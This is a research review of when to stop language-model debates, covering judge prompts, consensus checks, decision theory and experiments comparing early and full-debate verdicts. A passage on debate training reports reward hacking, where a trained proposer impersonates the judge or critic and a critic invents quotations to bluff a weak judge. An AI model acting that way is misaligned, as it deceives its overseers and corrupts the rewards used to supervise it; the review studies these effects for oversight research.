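# When to Stop a Language-Model Debate: Stopping Checks and Early Verdicts

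## How a judged debate runs, and what a stopping decision must weigh

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one, propose answers to a question, then read and reply to one another's arguments over a number of rounds. A judge, a vote or some other rule then determines the final answer. Researchers use debate to get better answers to questions of mathematics, fact or common sense, and to let a person or a weaker model supervise a system that knows more than they do. Every round takes time and money, and it can change a right answer to a wrong one as well as correct a mistake. Whoever runs a debate therefore needs a way of deciding, after each round, whether to take a verdict on the arguments so far or run another round.

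### Two formats

The version of debate meant for supervision goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed that two agents take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let the judge decide how long the debate ran. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended opposing answers to a question about it, one of them correct. The human judge had not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quoted. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty to hear another round.

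In the second format, no debater has a side to defend. Each debater first answers alone, then all of them simultaneously revise their answers after reading what the others wrote in the previous round. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this format, with a round cap (the maximum number of rounds) and a final answer that comes from a majority vote or a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) keeps the two formats separate because the first is meant for oversight and the second for improving reasoning.

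The signals available to a stopping rule also depend on the debate format. Peers can come to agree, which a stopping rule can use as a signal, but debaters with assigned answers keep disagreeing for as long as the debate runs, so the signal has to come from the judge. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that systems reach a decision in three main ways, by majority voting, a judge or consensus, and that almost all of them also cap the number of rounds to ensure the debate ends.

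### One debate, round by round

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) introduced a model judge prompted to end the debate once it sees a solution. A puzzle from the paper shows when in a debate the decision to stop is made. Circle A has one third the radius of circle B and rolls once around the outside of B without slipping. How many times does A revolve?

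In round 1 the affirmative debater answers 3, because B's circumference is three times A's. The negative debater answers 4: three turns about A's own centre and one more from the trip around B. (Four is right. The centre of A travels around a circle of four times A's radius, and a rolling circle turns once for every one of its own circumferences that its centre covers.)

The first stopping check, the decision to end the debate or continue, happens now. The partial transcript contains two answers and one argument for each. The negative debater spoke second and has already disputed the answer 3, but the affirmative debater has not had a chance to reply. A ruling now would be an early verdict. It would save the remaining rounds if it were for 4, but a ruling for 3 would be a premature verdict if further rounds would have corrected it.

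In round 2 the affirmative debater replies and the negative debater answers, so the second check can now consider whether the affirmative debater found any fault in the extra rotation. In the published example, the judge eventually finds for the negative side because the affirmative side left out one of the two rotations. If no check had ended the debate, the judge would have had to extract an answer from the whole transcript at the cap.

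Depending on the system, the check may use the full transcript, only the debaters' current answers, or a probability that the judge reports. Hu and colleagues use a moderator, a judge that also controls the length of the debate, which receives the question and the latest round of replies. No check has access to the correct answer, so each relies on a proxy for it.

### Stopping is not choosing

Picking the final answer, or adjudication, is a separate decision from stopping the debate, even when one model makes both. Hu and colleagues divide a moderator's work into monitoring (checking whether the debate is still making progress), control (continuing or stopping) and adjudication. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) separates stopping from adjudication more sharply, with a stopping rule that can be added to any debate recipe and assumes a working judge.

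Separating the decision to stop from the choice of answer helps in diagnosing failures. A debate that repeats itself or drifts into plausible irrelevance has gone on too long. If a debate contains the right argument but ends in the wrong answer, it may have stopped at a good moment, with the answer then chosen badly. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports evidence of both faults. It compared three-round peer debate with models revising their answers alone, on a set of hard school-mathematics problems. For debaters running the Ministral model, there were 100 questions on which solitary revision succeeded and debate failed. On 96 of them at least one of the ten debaters had the right answer in round 1, and on 56 a majority did, so a majority vote at that point would have got those 56 right. On the other 40 only a minority had the right answer, and stopping early would have helped only if a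 judge could recognise it. Because the sample includes only questions on which debate failed, it cannot show how many wrong answers the later rounds corrected.

### What another round can change

The score changes when an answer goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026) counts both together as the "flip ratio", the share of responses whose correctness changes between rounds. The ratio measures how unsettled the debaters' answers are, but not whether the changes improved the score.

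Suppose that 80 of 100 questions have the right answer after round 1, and that round 2 corrects 6 wrong answers and spoils 4 right ones. The flip ratio is 10%, and the 100 extra rounds raise the score by two, to 82. A perfect stopping check would continue on only the 6 questions that round 2 corrects, and finish with 86. The last row below adds an invented but more realistic check, which continues on 20 questions, including 5 of the 6 that round 2 would correct and 1 of the 4 it would spoil.

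| Policy after round 1 | Extra rounds | Right answers | Premature verdicts | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 80 | 6 | 0 |
| Always continue | 100 | 82 | 0 | 4 |
| Perfect stopper | 6 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Imperfect check | 20 | 84 | 1 | 1 |

Stopping immediately leaves 20 wrong answers, but only 6 of them are premature. The other 14 stay wrong through round 2, so no stopping rule can correct them.

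In real debates the balance is often worse than 6 to 4. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that debaters who changed their answers went from correct to incorrect more often than the reverse, including in later rounds. It is also hard to continue only the debates that would benefit. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether to accept an answer, and the debate ended at once if they agreed. When they disagreed at first, incorrect peer reasoning swayed the correct copy in 35–40% of cases. The damage therefore fell on the contested questions, which a sensible check would also select for more debate.

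### When a round is worth its price

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p be the judge's probability that the first is right. If the debate stops, the judge picks the likelier answer and expects to be right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Let c be the cost of a round, in the same units as accuracy: if a right answer is worth a dollar and a round costs two cents, c is 0.02. Write V(p) for the best the judge can expect from here on, net of costs, and p′ for the probability after one more round. Then

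V(p) = max{ max(p, 1 − p), E[V(p′)] − c }

and the judge should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. Statisticians have known this problem since the 1940s as sequential analysis. *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity* (2026) gives the rule in terms of losses: stop when the expected loss from deciding now is no greater than the cost of one more observation plus the expected loss after it. The same paper marks out a region where stopping is right whatever the next observation might bring. With equal losses of 1 for either mistake, the region is p ≤ c or p ≥ 1 − c. At a cost of 0.05, a judge who is 95% sure has at most 0.05 left to gain and should stop.

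Below that level, the value of another round depends on where it could move p. Suppose p is 0.70 and the next round will move it to 0.90 or 0.50 with equal chance. The first answer remains at least as good a choice in either case, so the verdict doesn't change. Expected accuracy stays at 0.70, the average of 0.90 and 0.50, and the round gains nothing. Now suppose the round will move p to 0.95 or 0.45 with equal chance. If p falls to 0.45, the judge switches sides and is right with probability 0.55, so expected accuracy rises to 0.75, the average of 0.95 and 0.55. This round is worth running if the penalty for an extra round is below 0.05.

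This calculation looks only one round ahead, so it can undervalue a round that leads to a better one. In the earlier example, the second round moves the judge to 0.90 or 0.50. If a third round would then move the judge from 0.50 to 0.80 or 0.20, a judge who stops at 0.90 and continues from 0.50 ends up right 85% of the time, after an average of 1.5 extra rounds. This plan is worthwhile if each round costs less than 0.10, even though the first extra round alone would not raise the judge's expected accuracy. *BEACON* (2025) applies the full look-ahead calculation to the related problem of how many answers to sample from a single model, and continues only while the expected gain exceeds the cost of one more sample.

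The value of a round also depends on what the judge is trying to maximise. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under that rule, the move from 0.70 to 0.90 or 0.50 raises the expected score by about 0.15, nearly three times the penalty for a round, because it improves the judge's probability even though it cannot flip the verdict. On average, human debaters gave their judges 0.09 bits of information a round, and their debates lasted 2.7 rounds. Debates between copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, lasted 3.8 rounds and conveyed almost no information. Judges of those debates would have scored better by stopping at the start and giving each answer a probability of 0.50.

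Judges sometimes chose poorly when to stop, even when they knew the penalty for continuing. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning. Nobody could test whether another round would have changed the verdict, because the judge learned the right answer as soon as the debate closed. Overconfidence probably plays a part. Judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time, and a judge who applies the rule above to an inflated probability will stop too soon.

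### Why more argument should not hurt, and why it does

For an ideal judge, further argument cannot lower expected accuracy, because the judge can always hear another round and keep the old verdict. The result is usually credited to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, and Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. A judge who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect to be moved in a particular direction, so the average of the possible later probabilities equals the present one, or E[p′] = p. Expected accuracy, max(p, 1 − p), is a convex function, and the average of a convex function is never below its value at the average. Hence E[max(p′, 1 − p′)] ≥ max(p, 1 − p). The gain is zero if nothing the debaters might say would change the verdict.

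So far this concerns the accuracy the judge expects. It applies to the accuracy an experimenter measures only if the judge's probabilities match the real frequencies. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that condition in a 1931 argument by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed that a better-informed bettor actually does at least as well as a less-informed one when the probabilities equal the observed frequencies. In a debate, the judge therefore needs a correct model of the debaters, including how often each kind of argument appears on the wrong side.

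If a judge is wrong about how rebuttals relate to the truth, another round can make its verdict much less accurate. Suppose the judge correctly gives the first answer a 0.70 probability of being right, and believes that the side with the right answer gives the more striking rebuttal three times in four. It therefore expects another round to raise its accuracy to 0.75. In fact, both sides are equally likely to give the more striking rebuttal, whichever answer is right. Half the time the rebuttal favours the second answer, so the judge lowers its probability for the first to 0.44 and switches its verdict to an answer that is right only 30% of the time. Its actual accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

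If a measured loss is more than sampling noise, one of the conditions must therefore have failed. The judge may overrate fluency or repetition, or may not update by anything like Bayes' rule. A judge that reads only the latest round may no longer have an earlier argument in view. A debater who expects another round may also hold an argument back for it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee can fail in games, where actions alter the probabilities of the states themselves.

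Peers who revise their own answers may behave very differently from the ideal judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models a debater as a set of weights on the possible answers. The debater adds one to an answer's weight for every peer that gave it, and ignores the peers' reasons. Right and wrong answers therefore gain followers in proportion to the support they already have, and the expected probability of the right answer stays the same from round to round. In Good's theorem, the judge's expected belief also stays the same, but only when averaged over both possible truths. In the example where the judge's belief moved from 0.70 to either 0.95 or 0.45, it rises to 0.79 on average if the first answer is true.

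*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with a theory in which debaters respond to content. In that theory, a reply strongly consistent with the right idea raises the expected correctness of the next round. Real debaters can do worse than either theory suggests. With five copies of a small Qwen model, Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five.

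### Counting the cost and the accuracy

Counting rounds is the simplest way to measure how much computation a debate uses, but the least exact. Each round takes one model call per debater, and a stopping check that uses a model adds another. With two debaters and a cap of three rounds, a debate that always runs to the cap and ends with one verdict needs seven calls. If a judge instead checks after every round, and gives the verdict in the same call when it stops the debate, each round takes three calls. Checking then saves calls only if debates last fewer than two and a third rounds on average.

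Tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill, measure expense more closely than calls do, because later calls include more text. If every round adds the same amount of text, a judge that rereads the transcript after each of five rounds reads fifteen rounds' worth, compared with five if it reads only once at the end. *HCP-MAD* (2026) found that token costs climb sharply as debaters and rounds increase, and Tillmann cites a derivation in which the text a final judge must read grows with the square of the number of debaters. Waiting time depends on the format. Peers can write in parallel, so a round lasts as long as its slowest reply, but when debaters speak in turn, their times add up. In both formats, a check that must finish before the next round starts adds to the wait.

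Accuracy is the share of final answers that match a reference answer, and differences in accuracy are often small. One of the test sets that Hu and colleagues used has 83 questions, so a single answer moves the score by 1.2 points, and Tillmann complains that many debate studies report no standard errors. The fairest comparison cuts the same debate at different points. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) did this with cutoffs at rounds 3 and 14, and found that the early rounds already achieved most of the useful performance. Similarly, to count premature verdicts, the experimenter lets each debate continue to the cap after the rule would have ended it, and checks which of the wrong early verdicts become correct.

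## A judge prompted to end the debate when it sees a solution

The judge in the rolling-circle debate is about the simplest kind of stopping check. It is a language model with a written instruction, no special training and no numerical threshold. It comes from *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, in which Tian Liang and colleagues tried to fix a weakness of self-reflection, that models tend to confirm their own answers when they review them. On the circle question, a model working alone answers 3 turns, and its review expresses confidence in that answer because it used the correct formula. In the debate, the negative side is instructed to disagree, so the judge also sees an argument for 4.

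### One judge, two modes

After both debaters have spoken, the judge decides whether the correct solution can be obtained from the debate so far. If so, the debate ends with that solution; otherwise, the debaters go another round. After three rounds without a solution, the judge switches to a second mode, in which it must extract an answer from the whole debate history, even if the arguments are unconvincing.

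Two other published debates went past the first round, and the extra rounds added much more in one than in the other. In the debate that gained less, the debaters translated a Chinese sentence that uses the verb "eat up" for what an army does to an enemy division. The affirmative side kept the literal wording, and the negative side proposed "eliminate". After round 1, the judge found merit in both and had no clear preference. In round 2, the negative side repeated that the verb means destruction in a military context, and the judge ruled for it. The negative side had already made that point in round 1, so the extra round did little except make the judge more willing to decide.

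The other debate concerned Alice, who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3. The affirmative side gave her average speed as 2. The negative side objected only that the question stated no distance. In round 2 the affirmative side pointed out that the two distances are equal, and the negative side then worked out that the average is 1.5, because a hill of length d takes d + d/3 = 4d/3 seconds to walk up and down, and 2d divided by 4d/3 is 1.5. Neither side had proposed 1.5 in round 1, so a judge choosing between them then could not have been right.

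### What the method achieved

Liang and colleagues chose tasks on which the obvious answer is usually wrong, including a set of 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 26.0% of these right when it answered directly, 28.0% when it reasoned step by step and 29.5% when it took a majority vote over several attempts. With debate it got 37.0%, or 22 more questions than with direct answers. GPT-4 alone got 51.0%. The debates generated 2.46 times as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning.

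The other task was to translate 1,000 ambiguous Chinese sentences into English. Professional translators rated the translations from 1 to 5. On the 200 sentences where a single word was ambiguous, debate raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating from 3.14 to 3.78, above GPT-4's 3.41. The gains on the other 800, where the grammar was ambiguous, were 0.24 points or less.

Ratings also depended on the judge. Debates between copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo received an average rating of 3.47 when the much weaker Vicuna-13b was the judge, against 3.69 when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. The judge affects both when the debate stops and which answer wins, so either could explain the difference.

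### Did the timing of the stop help?

Most translation debates ended after one round. Sentences that took longer had lower human ratings, and Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge extends the debate when the material is hard. They then made the judge answer after the same fixed number of rounds for every sentence. The best fixed length on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, was one round, but it still scored below the runs in which the judge chose when to stop. They concluded that forcing a debate to continue does harm, and that letting the judge stop it is important for ending it at the best moment.

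However, the comparison changes both when the debate stops and how the judge chooses the answer. In the forced runs the judge used its extraction mode, while in the free runs it mostly gave its verdict in the first mode. On sentences where the free judge stopped after round 1, the forced one-round run ended at the same point, so any systematic difference there must come from how the judge chose the answer.

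The published averages don't show whether the free runs lead because of when they stop or because extraction lowers the forced runs' scores. Suppose that 70 of every 100 free debates stop after one round, and that the free runs lead the forced one-round runs by one point on average. If extraction lowers the score of every sentence in the forced runs by one point, it explains the whole lead. If it has no effect, the 30 longer debates must have gained an average of 3.3 points.

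The forced runs can be compared with one another more safely because they all used extraction, and their scores peaked at one round. But longer transcripts may simply be harder to extract answers from. When Liang and colleagues added a third and fourth debater, they noticed that the judge had more trouble extracting an answer from the longer text. If one round is usually best, the obvious alternative to a stopping check is a fixed one-round debate that ends with the same verdict prompt, but they did not test this. Hu and colleagues later separated stopping from adjudication for a trained moderator and found that neither alone consistently produced the full gain.

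Nor can the averages show how many of the judge's early verdicts were premature.

### How a leaning becomes an early stop

Liang and colleagues counted which side the judge chose in four sets of 200 debates.

| Judge | Affirmative debater | Negative debater | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 |
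| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 120 | 77 | 3 |

They saw a consistent preference for the negative side, and a further preference for whichever debater ran on the judge's own model. The first row is weak evidence, because a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 104 to 87 about a quarter of the time. The 124 to 67 split in the second row is very unlikely to arise by chance, but it may not reflect bias. The affirmative side speaks first and tends to fall for the trap in the question, so a fair judge would also rule against it more often.

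The preference for the judge's own model has a similar problem, because GPT-4 judged both mixed pairings and was also the stronger debater. Separating favouritism from merit would require having GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same pairings, or counting how often each model won with a wrong answer.

If the leaning is real, it affects the length of a debate as well as its result. If a judge stops once it is 90% sure, and after round 1 the arguments justify 80% confidence in the negative side, or odds of 4 to 1, the debate should continue. But a leaning that multiplies the negative side's odds by 2.25 raises them to 9 to 1, which is 90%, and the judge stops. One in five of these verdicts is wrong, and the affirmative debater has no further round in which to explain why. When the arguments favour the affirmative side just as strongly, the same leaning cuts its odds to about 1.8 to 1, or 64%, and the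 debate continues, so the negative debater gets another round to correct any mistake.

The speaking order probably makes this worse. The negative debater speaks last in every round, so each check comes just after an argument that nobody has answered.

### Asking whether the debaters agree

In *Learning to Break* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2023), the judge has the narrower job of deciding after each round, yes or no, whether the two debaters have reached a consensus. The debaters answer separately in the first round and then respond to each other, and the debate lasts at most three rounds. They can also use passages from Wikipedia and Google. Once the debate ends, a separate summarizer, instructed not to add its own opinion, writes the final answer.

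The prompt instructs the judge to answer yes if all the answers are "correct and consistent" and no if they are inconsistent. It gives no instruction for answers that match but are wrong. However, the judge's role description instructs it to rely solely on whether the answers are coherent and aligned, so it should answer yes in that case too.

A judge can check whether two answers match much more easily than whether an argument is good enough, and it can do so without knowing anything about the subject. But the two checks can give different results. After round 1 of the circle debate, the debaters still disagreed even though a sufficient argument for 4 was already available, so a consensus judge would have continued for another round. Debaters can also agree on a false answer, in which case the judge correctly reports a consensus.

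The second case was common. With the open model Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and both sources of retrieved text, the debaters agreed on an answer to 93.2% of the questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require several steps of reasoning, but agreed on the right answer to only 34.2%. They therefore agreed on a wrong answer in 59% of the debates, compared with about 11% on TriviaQA, which has simpler factual questions.

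Wang and colleagues reported that their system used 27.5% fewer output tokens than a debate that runs to a fixed limit, and gave better answers. They attributed the reduction to the judge, but their debaters also had search results that the comparison system lacked, which may have changed how quickly they agreed. The token count excludes the text that the judge reads at each check.

### The wording of the check

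In their published role prompt, Liang and colleagues tell the judge to evaluate both answers each round and "decide which one is correct". A judge that followed this literally would pick a winner every round, so the judge in the translation debate departed from the prompt when it called the first round undecided.

In *Enhancing LLM Performance Through Debate*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to four programming tasks, including translating code and predicting its output. They studied 786 debates in which the judge had accepted no answer. In some, the debaters began with an acceptable or partly correct answer and moved away from it. In others, they began by disagreeing, then persuaded one another of the same wrong answer. One revised version therefore ends the debate as soon as the judge finds an answer acceptable on criteria specific to the task, such as whether translated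 code still does the same thing. Another lets the judge declare "no winner", explain what is wrong and ask the debaters to try again.

All 786 debates ended with the judge rejecting everything, so the sample contains no cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer. A judge that ended debates more readily would be expected to make more errors of that kind.

| Question put to the judge | Stops too soon when | Runs on needlessly when |
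|---|---|---|
| Has a correct solution emerged? | a wrong answer looks convincing | the judge sees merit on both sides and further argument won't separate them |
| Do the debaters agree? | they share a mistake | one debater holds out against a sound argument |
| Does any answer meet the task's criteria? | a flawed answer passes | the judge misapplies the criteria to a good answer |

Whether another round is worth running depends on what it could change, and none of these questions covers that. A judge that finds no solution after round 2 will order round 3 even if the debaters have no new arguments. It might be more useful to prompt the judge for the answer it favours, how confident it is, and what reply from the other side would change its answer.

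### Later tests

The whole method has mostly done poorly in independent tests. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, ran it with four models on nine benchmarks. It did not significantly beat single-model step-by-step reasoning in any of the 36 combinations. With GPT-4o-mini on the MATH benchmark, it scored 51.9%, against 72.9% for step-by-step reasoning. It corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones.

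In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) reran the method's official code with five models on seven text benchmarks. On average, the method did worse than a direct answer with every model, by 12.8 points with LLaMA3.1-8B and by 1.7 with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B.

A likely reason is that these benchmarks don't consist mainly of trick questions. If the first answer is usually right, a debater told to dispute it and a judge that favours that debater will lower accuracy. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Liang and colleagues also tested debate on ordinary addition and subtraction problems, where it scored 92.1%, compared with 87.3% for step-by-step reasoning.

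Neither evaluation measures the effect of early stopping on its own. Zhang and colleagues left the method out of their tests of debate length because its judge can end a debate early, which made it impossible to fix the number of rounds. The poor scores could therefore come from the assigned sides, the judge's choice of answer or the timing of the stop. Hu and colleagues kept the debaters the same and changed only how the answer was decided. In debates between peers with no assigned sides, a prompted judge did at least as well as majority voting in nine of ten comparisons, so the assigned sides may explain more of the poor scores than the judge does.

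How readily a prompted judge stops a debate seems to depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. The original judge usually stopped after a single round, while the untrained moderator that Hu and colleagues tested used nearly its full budget. Such a judge also has no setting where an operator can enter the cost of a round.

Newer systems still use prompted judges, but often give them less control over when the debate ends. One protocol in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) ends the debate without consulting the judge if all the debaters agree. Otherwise, the judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the arguments on eight qualities, including evidence and logical structure. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, the judge only rates how closely the debaters' positions align, and a statistical rule determines whether to stop.

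## Verdicts from opening arguments compared with verdicts from full debates

When a prompted judge ends a debate early, nobody learns whether the remaining rounds would have changed its verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal compared verdicts from opening arguments with verdicts from full debates. The judge gave one verdict of each kind on about 3,200 proposed answers.

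### The same answer, with less argument and more

In these debates, a proposer solves a problem, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. Both debaters then write two rounds of speeches, working simultaneously in each round, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The critic has no assigned side, and it loses if it objects to a solution that the judge accepts.

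Elasky and colleagues compared this full debate with three other formats. In opening-only debate, the judge reads only the solution and the critic's first assessment. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution in two speeches, with no critic. In opening-only consultancy, the judge reads only the solution. The two debate formats used the same solutions, so a changed verdict could not be due to a better or worse solution.

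Three pairings of debater and judge worked on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a solution is correct. The other two worked on the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where every cell of the answer must be correct. Working alone, the debater in every pairing could solve more problems than its judge, by about 9 to 50 percentage points.

The score was macro-F1, the equally weighted average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong solutions. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it scores 0.86 on the right solutions and 0 on the wrong ones.

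### What the later speeches changed

With the larger pair of Qwen models, the judge scored 0.66 when it saw only the solution and 0.69 when it also read the proposer's defence. Adding the critic's opening raised the score to 0.85, and with the later speeches included it was 0.83. Full debate also beat consultancy in both ARC pairings, by 14 and 16 points, and opening-only debate did about as well. In the remaining two pairings, neither full nor opening-only debate made a clear difference.

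The judge can only accept or reject a solution, so every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or introduces one. The last two columns below are therefore calculated from the published counts of changed verdicts and the change in the error rate.

| Debaters / judge | Answers | Same verdict | Premature verdicts after the opening | Right verdicts spoiled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 99.2% | 1 | 0 |
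| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 119 | 94.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 96.3% | 14 | 22 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 982 | 93.6% | 37 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 988 | 86.6% | 67 | 65 |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the verdicts after the opening and after the full debate agreed on 94 to 99% of answers. The larger Qwen judge gave 110 wrong verdicts after the opening. The full debate corrected only 14 of them and turned 22 right verdicts wrong, so the error rate rose from 11.3% to 12.1%. A perfect stopping check would have continued only on those 14 answers and lowered the error rate to 9.8%. Always stopping after the opening comes fairly close to that rate and cost 2.1 cents an answer, compared with 5.9 cents for the full debate, excluding the cost of producing the solution.

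With the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches also had almost no net effect, but they changed 132 verdicts. A perfect check would have cut the error rate from 22.6% to 15.8%, so a stopping rule could have helped much more with this judge. Some of those changes are probably random, since a model can give different verdicts on two readings of the same text, and no check could predict the random ones.

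Elasky and colleagues traced some of the spoiled verdicts to the judge's prompt. On one programming problem, the code was right and the critic said so, but after the full debate the judge rejected it for a bug that the code explicitly guards against. The prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and trace examples itself, which seems to have encouraged it to invent a bug. With a simpler prompt, full debate scored 0.85, the same as opening-only debate.

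### Whether the judge checks the critic

One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's code rejected only totals below n. When the judge saw only the solution, it went through the sample inputs and accepted the code. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried a three-node case that neither debater had run, found that the code built a tree with a total of 5 when asked for a smaller total, and rejected the solution.

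On one problem, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the code printed 4. The critic raised that input in its final speech. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table that credited the code with a special case for 0, which the code did not contain, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. An early verdict would have come before the critic's decisive argument, but waiting for that argument did not change the outcome.

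To see how common this was, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of full debates and 16% of opening-only debates. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 67%, 53% and 25%, in the same order. Both judges tended to repeat the critic's assessment without testing it. No person confirmed Claude Opus's labels, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling noise.

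Failure to check may not fully explain the null results, because the critics in those two pairings were also no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Even a judge that checked carefully would have had little to learn from them. A rerun of the larger Qwen debates shows that a critic's advantage over its judge matters. When a copy of the 122B debater replaced the 35B judge, the critic's opening added 5 points instead of 18, because the new judge already scored 0.80 on the solution alone. Five pairings are too few to separate the effect of the critic's skill from that of the judge's checking.

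### A third turn in training

A speech that leaves the verdict unchanged can still matter if developers use the verdicts to train the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is prone to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

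The debates varied in how many turns came before the verdict. With one turn, the judge saw only a proposed solution. With two, the model that wrote the solution also played an opponent, which critiqued the solution and gained whatever reward the proposer lost. A third turn let the proposer reply. The judge stayed fixed during training.

With one turn, the proposer soon began adding commentary posing as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With two turns, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for one turn. In preliminary runs, a third turn gave no further benefit.

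Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, three turns did better than two, and two better than one, in both how long the judge stayed reliable and how accurate the proposer was. The weakened judge with three turns produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with two. In the two-turn version, the critic had learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could answer, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

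This need not contradict the Qwen3-4B result, where a weak judge gained nothing from later speeches. At test time, the experimenter fixes the solutions and measures only how the speeches affect the verdicts. In training, the prospect of a reply can also change what debaters learn to write in earlier turns. Elasky and colleagues make the same distinction and limit their finding to verdicts at test time.

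The critics also had different incentives. In the test-time experiment, a critic did well by agreeing with a correct solution, so its opening was usually an honest assessment. Kenton's critic got a higher reward whenever the proposer lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. A reply is more valuable when the critic attacks correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

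Training also makes a judge's rare mistakes more common. If a judge accepts a certain trick on one answer in a hundred, the trick barely changes test results, but a model rewarded for using it will use it constantly. A stopping rule that works with untrained debaters may therefore fail once debaters have trained against it. For example, if the check always comes after the critic's turn, a critic rewarded for winning can learn to make claims that only a reply would expose.

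### Scoring unfinished debates

Another way to look for diminishing returns is to score a debate up to several different points. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, tried this in July 2026 as a small addition to a study of repetition. The debates had eight turns and used motions from a university debating championship. For 20 motions, a Gemini judge scored the first four turns, the first six and all eight. The average score for argument quality was about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the gain from later turns was indistinguishable from zero.

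Lai explicitly declines to treat this as support for a stopping rule. The confidence intervals were wide, and scores started above 8 on a ten-point scale, which left little room for improvement. The amount of repetition by an early turn did not reliably predict later gains. Lai asks for more motions, several judges, a stated penalty for each kind of error, and a trial in which the rule actually stops debates. The motions were policy questions with no reference answer, so no one could tell from the scores whether a verdict was premature.

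Another reason for caution about stopping a debate when it appears to repeat itself is that this would often cut off a reply. In the main study, Lai measured how closely each argument matched an earlier one and had a model classify 200 of the closest matches. The model classified 28.5% as redundant restatements, 35% as rebuttals and 36.5% as refinements. Rebuttals and refinements look similar to the earlier argument because they address it.

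### Stopping before the other side has replied

An early verdict can be unfair as well as mistaken if one debater has had no chance to answer. Opening-only debate has this flaw because the judge decides right after the critic's assessment. This did no measurable harm with the three judges that gained from debate, which wrongly rejected about the same share of solutions with or without the later speeches.

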